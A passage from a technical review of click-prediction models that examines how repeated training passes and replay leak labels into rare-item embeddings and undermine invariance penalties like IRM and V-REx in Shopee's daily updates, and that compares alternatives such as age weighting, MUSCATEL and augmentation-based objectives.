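A click model has two main parts. The embedding tables store a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each value of a feature, such as each product. The dense layers combine these vectors into a prediction. Every training example changes the dense layers, but a product's embedding changes only when that product appears in the example.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on about 1% of one day's examples from Alibaba's display advertising and tested it on examples from the next day. The two sets had about 10 million examples in total. Test AUC rose during the first epoch and fell abruptly when the second began. Alibaba's full production model showed the same drop at the start of the second epoch and of each later one. Models trained on two public datasets, one of which had only 150,016 examples, did too.

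The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time:

| No clear effect on the drop | Reduced or removed the drop |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Logistic regression instead of a neural network |
| Activation function | A slower optimiser or a very low learning rate |
| Batch size | Merging or discarding rare identifiers |
| Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting | Removing item identifiers |

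The changes to the network's training or features that reduced the drop also made the model less accurate, so training for a single epoch was still best.

Rare identifiers seem to be central to the drop. In the Alibaba data, each item identifier appeared 11 times on average, while each age group appeared about a million times. The rarest half of all identifiers made up 2.5% of occurrences, an average of between two and three appearances each. The drop disappeared when the researchers removed the identifiers of the displayed item and of the user's previously clicked items.

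Zhang and colleagues suspect that the dense layers receive different embeddings for an example once the model has trained on it. To test this, they measured how well a simple classifier could separate clicks from non-clicks using the embeddings alone. The separation jumped at the start of the second epoch for training examples but stayed level for test examples. The jump came from the item identifiers, not from broad features such as age.

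In another experiment, training only the dense layers after the first epoch still produced the drop, but training only the embeddings reduced it. So the model can get worse even when its embeddings no longer change, because the dense layers learn to use them differently.

### How a label leaks into an embedding

Lettich and Gupta (2026), in *Beyond One Epoch*, offer an explanation for this change. Suppose a shop has one recorded view of a lamp, and the visitor bought it. On the first pass, the model predicts the outcome before the purchase has affected the lamp's embedding. The update then moves the embedding towards "bought". On the second pass, the embedding already contains a trace of the outcome, so the dense layers can lower the training loss by relying more on the embedding. It contains no such trace of the next visitor's decision, so this extra reliance makes the prediction for that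 visitor worse.

They show this with a simple model. An item has a lasting signal $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, and each of its $N$ labels equals $\mu$ plus independent noise with variance $\nu^2$. The item's embedding is the average of its labels, so its error has variance $\Sigma = \nu^2/N$. A single weight $w$ stands for the dense layers, and the prediction is $w$ times the embedding. With squared loss, the best weights are

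$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \Sigma}, \qquad w_{\text{repeat}} = 1$$

A model that applies the weight learned from repeats to new examples has an extra loss of $\Sigma^2/(\tau^2+\Sigma)$. With $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\nu^2 = 4$, this gives:

| Appearances of the item | Best weight, new examples | Best weight, repeats | Extra loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.11 |
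| 100 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.002 |

For the item that appears twice, a weight of 1 gives a total loss of 6 on new examples, while ignoring the item gives 5. Repeated passes therefore train the model to rely on an embedding that it would do better to ignore.

Lettich and Gupta also produced the leak within a single epoch. They split each training step in two. They first updated the embeddings, then scored the same examples again and updated the dense layers. Compared with ordinary training, validation loss rose by 2.9% on film ratings from MovieLens, 13.1% on Amazon electronics reviews and 1.9% on Avazu, a mobile advertising dataset. When they updated the dense layers first, the loss changed by less than 0.5% on all three.

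The embeddings-first order also made predictions much more sensitive to the embeddings, especially those of rare values. These results are averages over only two random seeds, but the difference between the two orders is large. The harm occurred even though the model scored each example again immediately, so it does not depend on old data.

The effect of complete extra passes varied more. The next table gives test AUC after ordinary training for one to four epochs, averaged over five seeds:

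| Dataset | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon electronics | 0.852 | 0.859 | 0.840 | 0.823 |
| MovieLens | 0.677 | 0.644 | 0.593 | 0.510 |
| Avazu | 0.741 | 0.715 | 0.698 | 0.684 |

On Avazu, the second epoch lowered performance by 0.026, and the third brought the total drop to 0.043. The penalties at Shopee lowered performance by between 0.015 and 0.050, so repeated passes alone could cause drops of that size. On the Amazon data, however, the second epoch improved performance, which began to fall only in the third.

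Another test is to reinitialise the embeddings before each epoch, as in MEDA, a method described by Li and Lyu in *Adaptive Regularization for Large-Scale Sparse Feature Embedding Models* (2025). In Lettich and Gupta's comparison, MEDA's AUC after two epochs was at least as high as after one on all three datasets. This supports the idea that the embeddings store the leaked labels. *Mitigating Early Training Collapse in CTR Models* (2026) likewise links the phenomenon to rapid memorisation when most feature values are rare.

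### How well this fits the Shopee results

Shopee's data contain the kind of rare identifiers that this mechanism requires. The study lists 56 million items and about 0.7 billion training examples for the 13-day dataset. That is roughly 12 examples per item, close to Alibaba's average of 11. Item identifiers enter the model through features such as the list of a user's past purchases.

Shopee's dense layers were small, and Wang notes that industrial ranking models with a few million dense parameters tend to underfit because they train on so much data. If Shopee's models memorised examples, they probably did so in the embedding tables.

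The mechanism could also explain why the penalised models got worse from day to day while ERM improved. At Alibaba, test performance fell again at the start of each new epoch. With sliding windows, every daily update after the first includes data the model has already trained on, so the damage could build up.

The penalties' tie with ERM on KuaiRand-1K is harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the dataset's small size, but Zhang and colleagues saw the one-epoch phenomenon on a public dataset about 35 times smaller than KuaiRand-1K's training set. KuaiRand-1K also has only 6.7 million examples for 2.4 million videos, fewer than three per video, so its identifiers are even rarer than Shopee's.

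Two explanations could reconcile these results. ERM's ranking within groups was near chance, so the model may have learned little from the video identifiers. The methods may also have made the same number of passes over this dataset, though Zhu and colleagues do not report this.

Every example in a second epoch is a repeat, but a third of the examples in the three-day sliding window are new. Training on these new examples also makes the dense layers less likely to rely too much on rare embeddings, so each repeat may do less harm than in the epoch experiments. Lettich and Gupta studied repeated training on a fixed dataset and say their method would need changes for continual learning.

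### How repeats distort the penalty

Replay can also interfere with V-REx's comparison of losses across days. Suppose customers behave the same way on three consecutive days. The model has a loss of 0.30 on the newest day, but leaked labels lower the loss to 0.27 on the day it has seen once before and to 0.24 on the day it has seen twice before. V-REx treats these differences as a lack of invariance, although customer behaviour has not changed.

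With $\beta = 20$, the factors that V-REx applies to the three days' gradients are 2.2, 1.0 and −0.2. The negative factor pushes up the loss on the oldest day. This might undo some of the memorisation or erase useful knowledge from that day. No published experiment separates these effects.

IRMv1 also uses predictions on replayed examples, although it never compares losses between days. If the model has memorised the labels of those examples, its predictions can look too small or too large in ways that would not hold for new examples. The penalty then adjusts the model to correct an error that exists only on the training data.

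### Repeated passes and replay on a stream

Wang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Shopee's daily updates. They trained click models with ordinary ERM on Avazu, one hour of data at a time. In one test, they made ten passes over each hour's data before moving on. They measured AUC on unused examples from the same hour and on examples from the next hour.

AUC usually peaked with less training for the next hour than for the current hour, and next-hour AUC also tended to fall further after its peak. The mismatch was clearest early in the stream. Repeated passes can therefore hurt next-period predictions even when the training examples are only an hour old and the objective has no penalty.

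Leaked labels probably cannot explain the whole pattern. Neither set of test examples had contributed labels to the embeddings, so the leak should have hurt predictions on both. Performance fell more on the next hour, which suggests that the extra passes also fitted the model to patterns specific to the current hour, the explanation Wang and colleagues favour.

In the same study, however, replaying stored examples from earlier data raised next-hour AUC by between 0.0007 and 0.0018 in all four models tested. For most of the settings the researchers varied, models that did better on the previous hour also tended to do better on the next one, but for batch size the relationship was reversed. Replay also beat ordinary training in the streaming test on legal texts, and Netflix routinely mixes older examples into its daily updates.

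The harm from repeats must therefore depend on how the system uses them. A modest sample of old examples can help a model retain lasting patterns, but if two-thirds of each update consists of repeats, the dense layers have many more opportunities to exploit leaked labels. Controlling the embeddings can also change the outcome. When penalised for relying on uncertain embeddings, Lettich and Gupta's models did better after four epochs than after one.

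### What the rival explanations predict

The other possible causes are a penalty that is too strict, too much weight on old data, badly chosen windows and poor tuning. Accuracy on the next period cannot distinguish between most of them, because they all allow it to fall. Accuracy on past data is more informative if researchers separate the examples used in training from unused examples of the same period. The table shows what each explanation predicts relative to incremental ERM:

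| Explanation | Past examples used in training | Unused examples from the same past periods | Next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation through repeated passes | Higher | Far below the used examples | Lower |
| Penalty too strict | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Too much weight on old data | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Windows too alike to reveal instability | About the same | About the same | About the same |

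Zhu and colleagues report results only for the following day, so their data cannot fill in the two middle columns. Evidence from other studies makes some explanations more plausible than others.

A strict penalty is a plausible explanation for the failure. On Wild-Time, IRM-T lost accuracy on past examples held out of training in all six tasks, and memorisation is unlikely to have caused the loss, at least on arXiv. A strict penalty could also produce a daily decline at Shopee if each update removed a little more useful information. But the three penalties gave similar results, which suggests a shared cause, such as replay.

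Zhu and colleagues write that replay can make a model "overfit to outdated patterns", which combines two separate problems, repetition and age. A model can memorise even this morning's examples if it sees them three times, and a single pass over last month's examples can teach it outdated patterns.

Replay would give old data more weight. In the three-day window, the newest day supplies a third of each update. If the system replayed its full history, the newest day's share would fall from a half on day 2 to an eleventh on day 11. Even so, the oldest training day was only ten days older than the newest, and Shopee's product mix changed gradually. At Taboola, models trained on a full fortnight did better than models updated on fresh data alone. Data this recent would be unlikely to lower AUC by five points simply because of their age.

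Badly chosen windows can explain why a penalty doesn't help, but they explain a large drop in performance less well. If the windows are very similar, the penalty on the ERM predictor is small and the results should stay close to ERM's. Performance can suffer more if the windows differ in ways unrelated to spurious features. For example, if purchases are harder to predict on Saturdays, V-REx may give up accuracy on other days to make the losses equal. How much accuracy it gives up still depends on the penalty weight.

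Poor tuning can worsen any of the other problems, so it has no distinctive pattern. The test is whether a better setting restores the lost performance. If a very small penalty weight restores ERM's performance while replay stays the same, the original penalty was too strong. If performance is still low at a weight of zero, the cause is the replay or another part of the training procedure.

### The missing experiment

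To find out whether the penalty or the repeated passes caused the loss, researchers would need to vary them independently:

| Objective | One pass | Several passes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Incremental ERM, as in the original study | ERM with the same replay as the penalised models |
| Invariance penalty | Penalty computed within a single day | Penalty across days with replay, as in the original study |

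ERM with replay should use the same examples, sampling, batch sizes and number of updates as the penalised model. Setting the penalty weight to zero and leaving the rest of the code unchanged would do this.

To apply the penalty in one pass over the data, researchers could divide each day into four six-hour blocks and treat each block as an environment. All four blocks would then be available during the daily update, so no example would need a second pass.

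In the original study, incremental ERM had a purchase AUC of about 0.89 and IRM about 0.84. The two missing results would point to different causes:

| Cause of the loss | ERM, several passes | IRM, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes alone | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Penalty alone | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Both, contributing equally | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |
| Only the combination | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Morning differs from evening in other ways than Monday differs from Tuesday, so switching to blocks within a day changes the environments as well as the number of passes. Researchers should therefore also run the within-day penalty with several passes over the same day. Comparing the two within-day runs would show the effect of repetition with the environments held fixed.

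Two more ERM runs would separate the effect of repeating examples from the effect of their age. In the first, the model would make three passes over each new day and never return to older days. In the second, researchers would set aside some of each day's examples and use them for the first time two days later, so the model would train on older data without seeing any example twice. The control for the second run should train on the same number of examples without the delay.

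Researchers should repeat each run with several random seeds, report all three accuracy measures from the table of rival explanations, and break the results down by how often each item appears in the training data. If leaked labels are responsible, the losses should be largest for rare items and shrink when the model no longer uses item identifiers. A strict penalty could hurt predictions for common items too. Shopee has withheld the meanings of the features, but researchers can still count how often each value occurs.

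If a smaller version of the experiment used a random 1% of examples, the average number of appearances per item would fall from 12 to about 0.12, and most of the remaining items would appear only once. That could greatly exaggerate memorisation. Keeping all the examples for a random 1% of items would preserve how often each item appears, but it would break up the lists of products that shoppers saw together.

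## What works better on drifting data, and can invariance be learned without replay?

An invariance penalty is meant to drop any relation that has changed between past periods. Other methods keep such a relation and try to estimate its current or next strength. The linear example, in which the coefficient of the sales count $v$ fell from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5, shows how they differ. As before, the excess loss is the squared difference between the next coefficient and the weight on $v$:

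| Method | Weight on $v$ | Loss if next $a$ is 0.6 | Loss if 0.3 | Loss if −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age weighting, halving each period | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.24 |
| Last period only, with noise added to $v$ | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Straight-line forecast | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Exact IRM | 0 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the model trains on values of $v$ with random noise of variance 0.25 added, which makes it rely less on $v$. Exact IRM has the lowest loss only if the relation reverses. This fits the earlier rule that dropping a feature is better than keeping its last weight when less than half of the relation remains.

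### Weighting examples by age

The simplest of these methods multiplies each example's loss by a weight that falls with the example's age:

$$w(t) = e^{-\lambda (T-t)}$$

Here $T$ is the present and $t$ is the time of the example. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 per day, the weight halves about every seven days, and a 30-day-old example counts 5% as much as a new one.

A faster decay reduces the error from outdated data but increases the error from noise, because fewer examples count. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off for a quantity that drifts over time. Suppose the quantity rises by 0.01 a day, and each day brings one observation with noise of standard deviation 1. An average of the last four observations lags the true value by only 0.015 but has a noise error of 0.5, while an average of the last 100 lags by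 about 0.5 and has a noise error of 0.1. The best window is about 27 days, or about 126 days if the drift were ten times slower.

The speed of the drift is usually unknown, so Baby and colleagues avoid choosing a window. They convert the sequence of observations into wavelet coefficients, which describe changes over different lengths of time. They then shrink all the coefficients towards zero, which removes those small enough to be noise, and rebuild the sequence to get its latest value. Up to logarithmic factors, the error matches the best possible trade-off between lag and noise.

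Incremental training already weights examples by age. Suppose each daily update moves a coefficient $c$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its best value for that day, $a_t$:

$$c_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,c_t + \eta\,a_t$$

A day's influence then decays exponentially, because each later update multiplies it by $1-\eta$. A weighting scheme that beats ERM on pooled data may therefore add little to incremental ERM like Shopee's.

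### Which weights are best under random shifts

*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) works out when each weighting scheme is best. It assumes that every period's distribution is a random distortion of one common distribution. All possible examples are divided into many small groups, such as views of discounted lipstick that end in a purchase. In period $t$, each group's frequency in the common distribution is multiplied by a random factor $W^t$, whose average is 1. Because the groups are defined partly by the label, these distortions can change both the mix of products and the purchase rates.

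If the average loss from $k$ periods ago has weight $\beta_k$ in training, the expected excess loss in the next period is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(W^{T+1} - \sum_k \beta_k W^{T+1-k}\big)^2\Big] + \sum_k \beta_k^2\, r_{T+1-k}$$

The first term measures how far the weighted past is from the next period. The second is sampling noise, and $r$ is smaller for periods with more examples. The best weights depend on which term dominates and how the distortions develop:

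| Situation | Best weights |
|---|---|
| Sampling noise dominates | Every example counts equally |
| Shifts dominate, and a fraction $\varphi$ of each distortion carries over to the next period | $\varphi$ on the latest period, with the rest spread evenly |
| The same, but part of each random change is undone in the next period | Exponential decay, plus a small even part |

The second row resembles the earlier result that the best weight on a drifting feature is $\rho a$, the last coefficient $a$ multiplied by the fraction $\rho$ that typically survives. In the third row, some of the latest period's distortion is about to disappear, so that period is a less reliable guide and averaging several recent periods helps. For example, if 90% of a distortion carries over but half of each new random change is undone, the most recent periods get weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on, and the remaining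 0.2 is spread evenly over the whole history.

Jeong and colleagues tested the weights on Yearbook, the school portrait dataset from Wild-Time. They took networks already trained with various methods, kept their internal features and fitted a new final layer on weighted data. They used cross-validation to set the balance between even, latest-period and exponential weights.

| Original training method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after weighting |
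|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.9 (3.5) | 84.0 (0.8) |
| IRM | 78.0 (3.4) | 80.2 (0.7) |
| GroupDRO | 76.4 (3.7) | 76.2 (2.0) |
| CORAL | 75.8 (1.2) | 81.3 (1.2) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations over three networks. IRM's features were less useful than ERM's even after weighting, which suggests that the penalty had removed information the final layer could have used. However, the comparison does not include a final layer fitted with equal weights, so some of the gains may come from refitting alone.

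In a second test, they predicted the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices, updating the model weekly. Their estimated weights beat both equal weighting and training on the last ten weeks, but only matched ordinary exponential weights, which they closely resembled.

The theory assumes that every group's distortions follow the same random process. A sale that affects cosmetics far more than furniture violates this assumption. Jeong and colleagues intend the method for the unpredictable changes that remain after a model has accounted for trends, seasons and known events.

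### MUSCATEL

Jain and Shenoy let the rate of decay depend on the example. Their method, MUSCATEL, starts from a fixed set of decay rates $a_k$, from slow to fast, and a small network called the scorer decides how to mix them for each input $x$:

$$w(x,t) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, e^{-a_k (T-t)}$$

Suppose there are two decay rates, with half-lives of 7 and 90 days. If the scorer puts 90% of the mix on the fast rate for a cosmetics view and 90% on the slow rate for a furniture view, then after four weeks the cosmetics view has a weight of 0.14 and the furniture view 0.73.

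The main model trains on examples weighted by the scorer, and the system then measures the model's loss on data recorded just after the training period. It adjusts the scorer in the direction that would have lowered that loss, and the cycle repeats. This optimises the weights directly for predictions in the following period, whereas an invariance penalty encourages similar behaviour across past periods.

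The largest test used 39 million photographs taken between 2004 and 2014, and the task was to predict which of 712 regions each came from. The models trained on about 54 months of photographs, with the next six months for validation and the following 60 for testing. These are the accuracies in each test year:

| Method | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.9 | 44.1 | 41.0 |
| RHO-Loss | 47.2 | 46.0 | 43.3 |
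| MUSCATEL | 49.1 | 48.4 | 47.2 |

(The original caption calls these error rates, but the text treats them as accuracies.)

ERM lost 4.9 points between the first and fifth years, and MUSCATEL lost 1.9. Part of MUSCATEL's lead over ERM may come from the validation photographs, which are more recent than the training data and guide its scorer. RHO-Loss also used these photographs, to select training examples, but MUSCATEL beat it by 3.9 points in the fifth year. A simpler version of MUSCATEL with a single decay rate beat ERM, a mixture of rates did better, and a mixture that depended on the example did best.

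IRM was not among the baselines on the photographs. On Wild-Time, MUSCATEL's accuracy on future data was higher than the published IRM-T figure for all five tasks compared, by 2.3 points on Yearbook and 13.8 on arXiv. In Jain and Shenoy's table, LISA, a method that blends pairs of training examples, scored higher than MUSCATEL on Yearbook (83.7% against 82.8%), although they write that MUSCATEL beat every baseline on Wild-Time. In the original benchmark results, fine-tuning, which their table leaves out, reached 50.3% on arXiv, slightly above MUSCATEL's 49.6%.

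MUSCATEL trains offline, and its test accuracy on the photographs was still rising after 75 epochs. Click models often cannot train for that many epochs because of the one-epoch phenomenon. Jain and Shenoy also built a version that trains on about three months of photographs at a time and then discards them. This version started the test period about six points less accurate than the offline model and took around three and a half years of updates to catch up, even though the offline model received none. For these photographs, training on the whole history helped more than frequent updates. This may not hold for shoppers' behaviour, which probably changes faster than the photographs' locations.

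### Simulating change with altered copies

Zhu and colleagues propose a method for Shopee that needs no old data. It alters today's examples to imitate the fluctuations of a typical week, then trains the model to represent the original and altered versions similarly.

For each example, the system makes up to four copies and changes a random subset of the features in each:

- Numerical features, such as an item's click count, move up or down by at most two bins. A count in bin 7 might move to any bin from 5 to 9.
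- In lists such as a user's past purchases, the system hides each entry with a probability of 20%.
- For categorical features, it sets some embeddings to zero.

An encoder turns each copy's features $x$ into a representation $z$. The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary loss on the unaltered example. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}$ is the squared distance between each copy's representation and the average over the copies, so minimising it pulls the representations together. On its own, this term would be lowest if every user and item had the same representation, which would be useless. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ prevents that by requiring a second network to rebuild the features from the representation. For example, if two shoppers both like iPhones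 but only one cares about price, the representation has to keep that difference.

The name ELBO, short for evidence lower bound, comes from the derivation. If $s$ denotes the stable factors and $q$ the encoder's distribution over representations, then

$$\log p(x,y \mid s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x \mid z) + \log p(y \mid z) + \log p(z \mid s) - \log q(z \mid x)\big]$$

The first three terms on the right lead to the reconstruction, prediction and pulling-together losses. The last term is constant because the encoder's variance is fixed.

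On the 13-day Shopee data, the method had the best scores for every label:

| Method | Clicks, AUC | Purchases, AUC | Purchases, GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7977 | 0.8920 | 0.8228 |
| Ordinary training on altered copies | 0.7982 | 0.8917 | 0.8249 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.8012 | 0.8894 | 0.8228 |
| ELBO objective | 0.8042 | 0.8934 | 0.8297 |

Altered copies barely helped without the additional losses. Contrastive learning, which pulls copies of one example together and pushes different examples apart, improved predictions of clicks but not of purchases. This fits the argument that reconstructing the features preserves details that matter for rare labels, but the study does not test the ELBO objective without its reconstruction term.

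With the MMoE network, click AUC rose by 0.0035 instead of 0.0065, and purchase AUC rose by 0.0030 instead of 0.0014. On KuaiRand-1K, where the invariance penalties had tied with ERM, the AUC for likes rose from 0.9053 to 0.9112, an increase of about twice the reported margin of error for ERM.

In the two-week live trial, sales value per user was 2.33% higher with the new model than with incremental ERM, and human ratings of search relevance were 0.2% higher. When the one-day sale began, the new model's hourly AUC fell less than ERM's and recovered faster. Zhu and colleagues give no margin of error for the sales figure, and the trial included only one major promotion.

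Four copies raised the training time per batch from 995 to 1,611 milliseconds, while one copy raised it only to 999. Performance changed little between one and four copies, so one might be enough. Each copy reuses the example's features but not its label, so the extra computation should not cause the label leak that Lettich and Gupta describe.

The method trains the model to be invariant to changes that the researchers chose in advance. These changes alter numerical features in the same way whether or not a feature's relation to purchases is stable. They also leave the label unchanged, so no altered copy represents a day when the same product at the same price sells three times as well. The method may therefore help partly as general protection against overfitting. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the changes are only an approximation and suggest learning realistic ones from data.

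### Predicting the next update

A model for tomorrow would ideally train on tomorrow's data. *Future Gradient Descent for Adapting the Temporal Shifting Data Distribution* (2022) describes a way to approximate this. Training changes a model's parameters $\theta$ by following the gradient of its loss, so the method predicts what the gradient will be on the next day's data. The prediction is a weighted mix of the gradients from the last $b$ days:

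$$\nabla R_{T+1}(\theta) \approx \sum_{i=0}^{b-1} \alpha_i\, \nabla R_{T-i}(\theta)$$

A second network, the meta-network, takes summaries of those days' features and outputs the weights $\alpha_i$. When the next day's data arrive, the system computes the true gradient and trains the meta-network to reduce the squared error of the predicted gradient. It then uses the updated meta-network to train the recommender for the following day.

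Researchers designed IRM for a very different setting, one without this feedback. When a model is trained on data from several hospitals and deployed at a new one, there is no chance to correct it after its first failure, so protecting against the worst case makes sense. A click model's predictions, by contrast, are checked against new data every day.

The researchers tested the method on two advertising datasets and measured performance on the following day each time. The table shows the average AUC for DeepFM, a common model for predicting clicks. The "equal mix" gives every day in the window the same weight.

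| Dataset | Days in window | Equal mix | Predicted mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 2 | 0.6265 | 0.6504 |
| Criteo | 3 | 0.6365 | 0.6692 |
| Criteo | 5 | 0.6615 | 0.6885 |
| Avazu | 2 | 0.7431 | 0.7434 |
| Avazu | 3 | 0.7450 | 0.7455 |

Training took about 15% longer with the meta-network. The gains were large on Criteo but negligible on Avazu, possibly because Avazu's days differ less from one another. On Criteo, the predicted mix over three days also beat the equal mix over five and took less time to train.

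Despite its name, the method usually cannot extend a trend, because the meta-network ends with a softmax, which makes all the weights positive and sum to 1. In the linear example, any such weighted average of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Reaching the straight-line forecast of 0.3 would require weights of 2 on the last period and −1 on the one before. The softmax is optional, but it keeps the predicted gradients from becoming too large. With it, the method is a form of age weighting whose weights can change every day. That could help with recurring shifts. For example, if the coefficient alternated between 0.9 and 0.5, the meta-network could put all the weight on the period before last.

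### Learning invariance one environment at a time

None of these methods compares a relation across real past periods. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel try to do this in *Continual Learning of Domain-Invariant Representations* (2026), for the case where environments arrive one after another and most old data are no longer available. They adapt V-REx, CORAL, Fishr and two other invariance methods, but not IRM.

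Their first versions store no old examples, only a summary of each past environment. For V-REx, the summary is the average loss $\bar r_{e}$ at the end of training on environment $e$. While training on environment $s$, the penalty pulls the current loss $\hat r_s$ towards the stored values:

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{e<s} \big(\hat r_s - \bar r_e\big)^2$$

A stored loss has no gradient, so this penalty cannot change how the model treats the old environments. Across three datasets, average accuracy in an unseen environment was 40.4%, compared with 38.0% for fine-tuning on each environment in turn. Most of that gain came from one dataset, where the gain was smaller than the standard error. The version based on CORAL gained 3.5 points, and another version lost almost 20. ER-ACE, a method that replays old examples without an invariance penalty, reached 57.4%.

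The versions that worked better use replay, though only from a buffer of 1,000 or 5,000 examples in total. Each training step combines examples from the current environment with stored examples from every earlier one, so that the usual penalty can be computed with the current parameters. A further term keeps the model's behaviour on the stored examples close to what it was when their environment was new. In the V-REx version, this term compares the model's current outputs with its outputs at that time.

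Janetzky and colleagues tested these versions on six datasets, training on a sequence of environments and testing on a new one. The averages combine accuracy on five datasets with macro-F1 on the sixth:

| Method | Average score in the new environment |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 50.4 |
| ER-ACE (replay without an invariance penalty) | 62.8 |
| V-REx with replay | 63.4 |
| CORAL with replay | 64.7 |

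Replay seems to account for most of the improvement over fine-tuning. V-REx adds 0.6 points to ER-ACE's score and CORAL adds 1.9, although ER-ACE differs in other ways. A cleaner control would use the same buffer and the same extra term with a penalty weight of zero. Janetzky and colleagues report a larger lead of about four points over strong replay methods when buffers are half or a quarter of the original size. The penalties may therefore help more when little old data is available.

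The environments in the paper are image rotations, types of image corruption, hospitals and wilderness areas. None is a period of time, although the paper uses "time" for an environment's place in the training sequence. The results therefore do not show that the method can find what stays stable in a gradually changing stream. Where there are no natural boundaries, the paper suggests creating artificial ones, which brings back the problem of choosing time windows.

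Such a small buffer would also be a poor fit for Shopee. Only 0.4% of examples contain purchases, so a random buffer of 5,000 examples would contain about 20 purchases. Spread over ten past days, that is two a day, far too few to tell whether the loss had changed. The model would also train repeatedly on the same few examples, which is risky for rare items.

Future Gradient Descent suggests another way to compare several days of data without training any model on the same example twice. With a three-day window, Thursday's model starts from the checkpoint that served on Monday, which has not trained on Monday's data. It then makes one pass over the data from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday together. Friday's model is built the same way from Tuesday's checkpoint. The system has to store three days of data and do about three times as much training as with daily updates.

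V-REx or IRMv1 could use the same schedule, because all three days would be available at every training step. The tests of Future Gradient Descent did not include an invariance penalty, so it is unknown whether using one on this schedule would avoid the losses seen at Shopee.
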